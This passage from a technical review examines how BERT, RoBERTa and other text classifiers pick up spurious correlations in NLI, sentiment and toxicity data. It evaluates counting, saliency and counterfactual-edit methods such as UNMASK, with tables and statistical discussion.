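| Replace the subject with a more general word | 389 | 21.8% |
| Add an opposite adjective to a different noun | 281 | 71.1% |
| Add an adjective to the subject of a contradiction | 1,470 | 45.6% |

They tested only pairs that BERT had originally classified correctly. But they often made several versions of a pair and counted an error if BERT gave any version the label that the pattern favours. The rates therefore depend partly on how many versions each pair had, and are higher than the share of individual edits that misled BERT.

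A smaller, hand-written experiment is more convincing. The researchers took ten contradictions with opposite adjectives, simplified them, and wrote four control versions and one test version of each. In one test, the premise was "a dog running down a white path" and the hypothesis was "a black dog running down a path". The correct label for this pair is neutral. The controls included the same pair with one adjective removed. BERT classified all 40 controls correctly but wrongly predicted contradiction in nine of the ten tests. It evidently treated opposite adjectives as a contradiction even when they described different things.

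To remove all context, Gardner and colleagues gave a classifier a single word as the entire premise or hypothesis and left the other sentence empty. They compared the 50 words with the highest z for a label with the 50 with the lowest. On SNLI, the high-z words raised the predicted probability of their label by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. No other words can interfere, but the inputs are even less natural than the gapped texts in deletion tests. Gardner and colleagues caution that the model may treat these words differently in a real sentence.

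Training on a spurious correlation can also change which words a model represents as similar. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, trained RoBERTa on Amazon reviews selected so that "movie" appeared only in negative ones. The words represented most similarly to "movie" included "film" and "picture" before training, and "disappointing" and "flawed" afterwards. Chew and colleagues measured how far the sentiment of a word's 100 nearest neighbours had shifted. The score for "movie" was 67.4 after training on these reviews and 0.09 after training on an unbiased sample, while "film" scored 0.03 both times. However, they judged the neighbours' sentiment with a model trained on the unbiased sample, which someone with only the biased data wouldn't have.

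Compared with these experiments, Friedman and colleagues offer little evidence against saliency. They show only the two heatmaps mentioned earlier, which use the L2 norm of integrated gradients. For the same two SNLI pairs, they ranked the grammar's rules by how much more common each was with the predicted label than with the true one. The top rules delete a prepositional phrase, which occurs twice as often in entailments, or add one, which is more common in neutral pairs. These explanations are more specific than the highlights. But two examples can't establish how often either method finds a shortcut, and the researchers leave a quantitative comparison to future work. They also didn't try the L2 norm of the plain gradient, which found planted tokens in BERT most reliably.

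### Executable features and counterfactual edits

In August 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava combined automatic discovery, counting and editing in a method called UNMASK. Its main steps for MNLI were:

1. Have GPT-4o propose surface patterns, written as code, from batches of 40 unlabelled pairs out of a balanced sample of 5,000. This produced 625 candidates.
2. Repair or discard code that doesn't match its description, and merge near-duplicates. This left 172 features.
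3. Run every feature on 70% of the sample and test its association with each label, keeping associations with an odds ratio of at least 1.5.
4. Repeat the test on the other 30%, then keep the ten features with the best combination of odds ratio, frequency and precision.
5. Check whether each classifier predicts the associated label unusually often when the feature is present but the true label is different.
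6. Rewrite pairs to remove the feature while keeping the correct label the same, and measure how much the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

Step 3 uses Fisher's exact test, which calculates a p-value, the probability of an association at least as strong as the one observed if the feature and the label were unrelated. With 172 features and three labels, this means 516 tests, so about 26 would pass at the usual 5% level by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure corrects for this by sorting the m p-values from smallest to largest, finding the largest rank k whose p-value is at most 0.05k/m, and accepting the first k associations. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted associations should then be false.

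In step 6, GPT-4o writes the edits, the feature's own code confirms that it is gone, and a different language model labels the new pair without seeing the intended answer. A feature counts as used if the edits lower the probability by more than 3 points on average and the change is significant at the 1% level. The table shows the ten features, with BERT's average change over three training runs:

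| Feature | Label | Odds ratio | Share of that label's pairs | Change in BERT (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | 88.5% | −15.0 | Both |
| Over half of the shorter sentence's words in common | Entailment | 3.18 | 38.7% | −13.2 | Both |
| Over 40% of all distinct words in common | Entailment | 3.08 | 26.2% | −11.4 | Both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 31.6% | −7.9 | Both |
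| A word like "never" or "nothing" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 6.4% | −8.6 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 9.1% | −11.1 | Both |
| "Is", "are", "was" or "there" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 4.2% | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 2.0% | −6.7 | BERT |
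| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 1.6% | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 1.0% | −7.4 | Neither |

BERT used nine of the ten features and RoBERTa used six, although all ten had passed the counterexample check in step 5 for both models. Errors on counterexamples alone would therefore have suggested that RoBERTa also relied on the other four, for which the edits provided no good evidence.

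Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last feature, with its odds ratio of 10.01, as proof that a model doesn't necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. The general point is right, but this feature is poor evidence for it. BERT's average change was −7.4 points, larger than for two of the features they count BERT as using. This feature had only 27 original pairs, so the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size. The odds ratio is also uncertain because, given the feature's frequency and precision in the 1,500 held-out pairs, it probably comes from about six pairs, five of them contradictions.

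The three features that only BERT used support the point better. RoBERTa's probabilities changed by less than 3 points on the same edited pairs, although the features have odds ratios of 3.35 to 8.05. These samples are also small, at 47 to 78 pairs. The clearest case is the combination of "is" or "there" with "no", where RoBERTa's probabilities barely changed over 78 pairs.

### What else the edits change

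Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit can't hold everything else fixed. When a pair has several of the ten features, the edit is meant to remove them all, so the measured change is an upper bound on the effect of any one of them. Three of the nine features that BERT used are versions of lexical overlap, so the nine are far from independent.

Their own example shows another problem. In the original hypothesis, neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form because "no one" knows the style. In the edited version, they "cannot" take it because the style is "unknown". The code counts the negation as removed because "cannot" isn't on its list of negation words. Such an edit tests whether the classifier depends on the listed words, not on negation itself.

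Some edits may also change the correct label. A human reviewer found that 45 of 50 edited inference pairs clearly kept it, while the other five narrowed or softened the meaning, for instance from "never" to "rarely". If a tenth of the edits changed the label, even a perfect classifier's probability for the original label could fall by up to 10 points on average, which is as large as many of the effects in the table. On a more lenient reading of the five cases, none of the labels changed. RoBERTa responded little to the same edits, so label changes are unlikely to explain the effects of the three features that only BERT used. The six features that both models used have no such control.

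### Why did the sentiment words have no effect?

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the method to BERT classifiers for SST-2 and IMDB, each trained once. The ten features selected for each dataset were nearly all lists of sentiment words, such as "superb" and "excellent", with average odds ratios of about 5. They had enough texts to test five features on SST-2 and eight on IMDB. The edits changed the predicted probability by an average of only 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 points on IMDB, and BERT counted as using none of the features.

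They expected this result, because sentiment words express what the task measures. But they conclude that the models have learned to ignore these correlations, which doesn't follow. The edits had to preserve the label, so a rewrite of "a superb film" had to remain positive. A classifier that relies entirely on sentiment words would barely change its prediction if the new wording was equally enthusiastic. The result shows that BERT doesn't depend on these particular words when others express the same opinion. Replacing "superb" with a neutral word would probably, and rightly, change the prediction.

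In a large set of online comments, removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", along with any other listed features, lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 67 points. This was the largest effect of the ten features, but insults are legitimate evidence of toxicity, so the size of an effect doesn't show whether a feature is a shortcut.

None of the ten IMDB features involved ratings, even though Friedman and colleagues' grammar found rating features and the odds ratio for high ratings would have placed them near the top of the list. GPT-4o probably never proposed them in a usable form. A search that relies on a language model checks only the features the model generates, while a grammar-based search ranks every branch the grammar can build.

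### From a change in prediction to an odds ratio

Under ideal conditions, there is an exact link between the effect of an edit and the correlation in the training data. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, derive it for a two-label classifier. If an edit changes a shortcut from value s′ to value s, the log-odds of label 1 rise by

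λ(s) − λ(s′), where λ(s) = log [P(s | label 1) / P(s | label 0)].

For a feature that is either present or absent, this difference is the logarithm of its odds ratio. An odds ratio of 3 would triple the predicted odds, raising a probability of 50% to 75%.

The link holds only if the classifier's probabilities match the training data exactly, the shortcut is independent of the rest of the relevant content once the label is known, and the edit changes nothing else. Real classifiers don't satisfy the first condition, as RoBERTa's results on MNLI suggest. We therefore can't use an odds ratio to determine how strongly a classifier relies on a feature, or use the effect of an edit to determine the odds ratio.

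The formula is still useful for choosing what to measure. Given Friedman and colleagues' counts for IMDB, replacing a high rating with a low one should lower the log-odds by about 8, but an ideal classifier would still predict positive for any review whose other words made it at least 97% likely to be positive. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues reversed the ratings, 34% of BERT's predictions flipped, which is compatible with very strong reliance on the ratings. The average change in log-odds is a better measure than the share of flipped predictions because it also includes changes too small to flip a prediction.

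Matton and colleagues use this average to estimate how strongly a large language model relies on a known shortcut, such as gender in biographies labelled by occupation. They need only unlabelled texts and an editing model. They also warn that the editing model may produce one version with a natural substitution but another only with a longer or less fluent rewrite, so the two can differ in more than the shortcut.

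### Features nobody has described, and single predictions

Counting can only find correlations with the features on the list. Single-word statistics miss combinations and often return many versions of the same idea. In the toxicity data, the ten words with the highest PMI were all insults, while UNMASK's features covered six of the dataset's eight main identity groups, including Muslims and LGBTQ people. But UNMASK can't find topic, style or other patterns that nobody can write as a short program. When Ravuru and Srivastava searched one set of human preferences between chatbot answers, none of 95 candidates passed the tests. The researchers couldn't tell whether the data had no surface patterns or had patterns that their features couldn't express.

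*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a way to search for correlations without naming features first. A sparse autoencoder finds features in each text, and the method looks for pairs that occur together unusually often. A language model then checks which texts have each feature, so that the statistic doesn't depend on the autoencoder alone. In one test, the researchers added ten texts with an artificial correlation, such as Croatian text full of emojis. The method recovered these small correlations, while a language model that read the dataset in batches of 1,000 texts did so unreliably. For a classification dataset, one could treat the label as one of the two features.

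Local explanations are another source of candidates. Clusters of saliency scores revealed the ratings in IMDB, which UNMASK's ten features missed. A saliency score used this way doesn't have to be right every time, because counting and editing can rule out a bad candidate.

They can also help connect a known correlation to a particular prediction. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) took the SNLI words with the highest PMI and scored the words in individual pairs by removing them one at a time. Most of the known artifacts ranked high, often as the most important word in the input. This suggests the model used them in those predictions, though deletion scores have the weaknesses described earlier.

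Removing the listed negation words from MNLI pairs lowered BERT's probability for contradiction by 7.9 points on average. The effect on one pair could be much larger or zero, so the average doesn't show how much these words affected a particular prediction. If someone disputes a prediction, a saliency score can suggest which word to edit and test.
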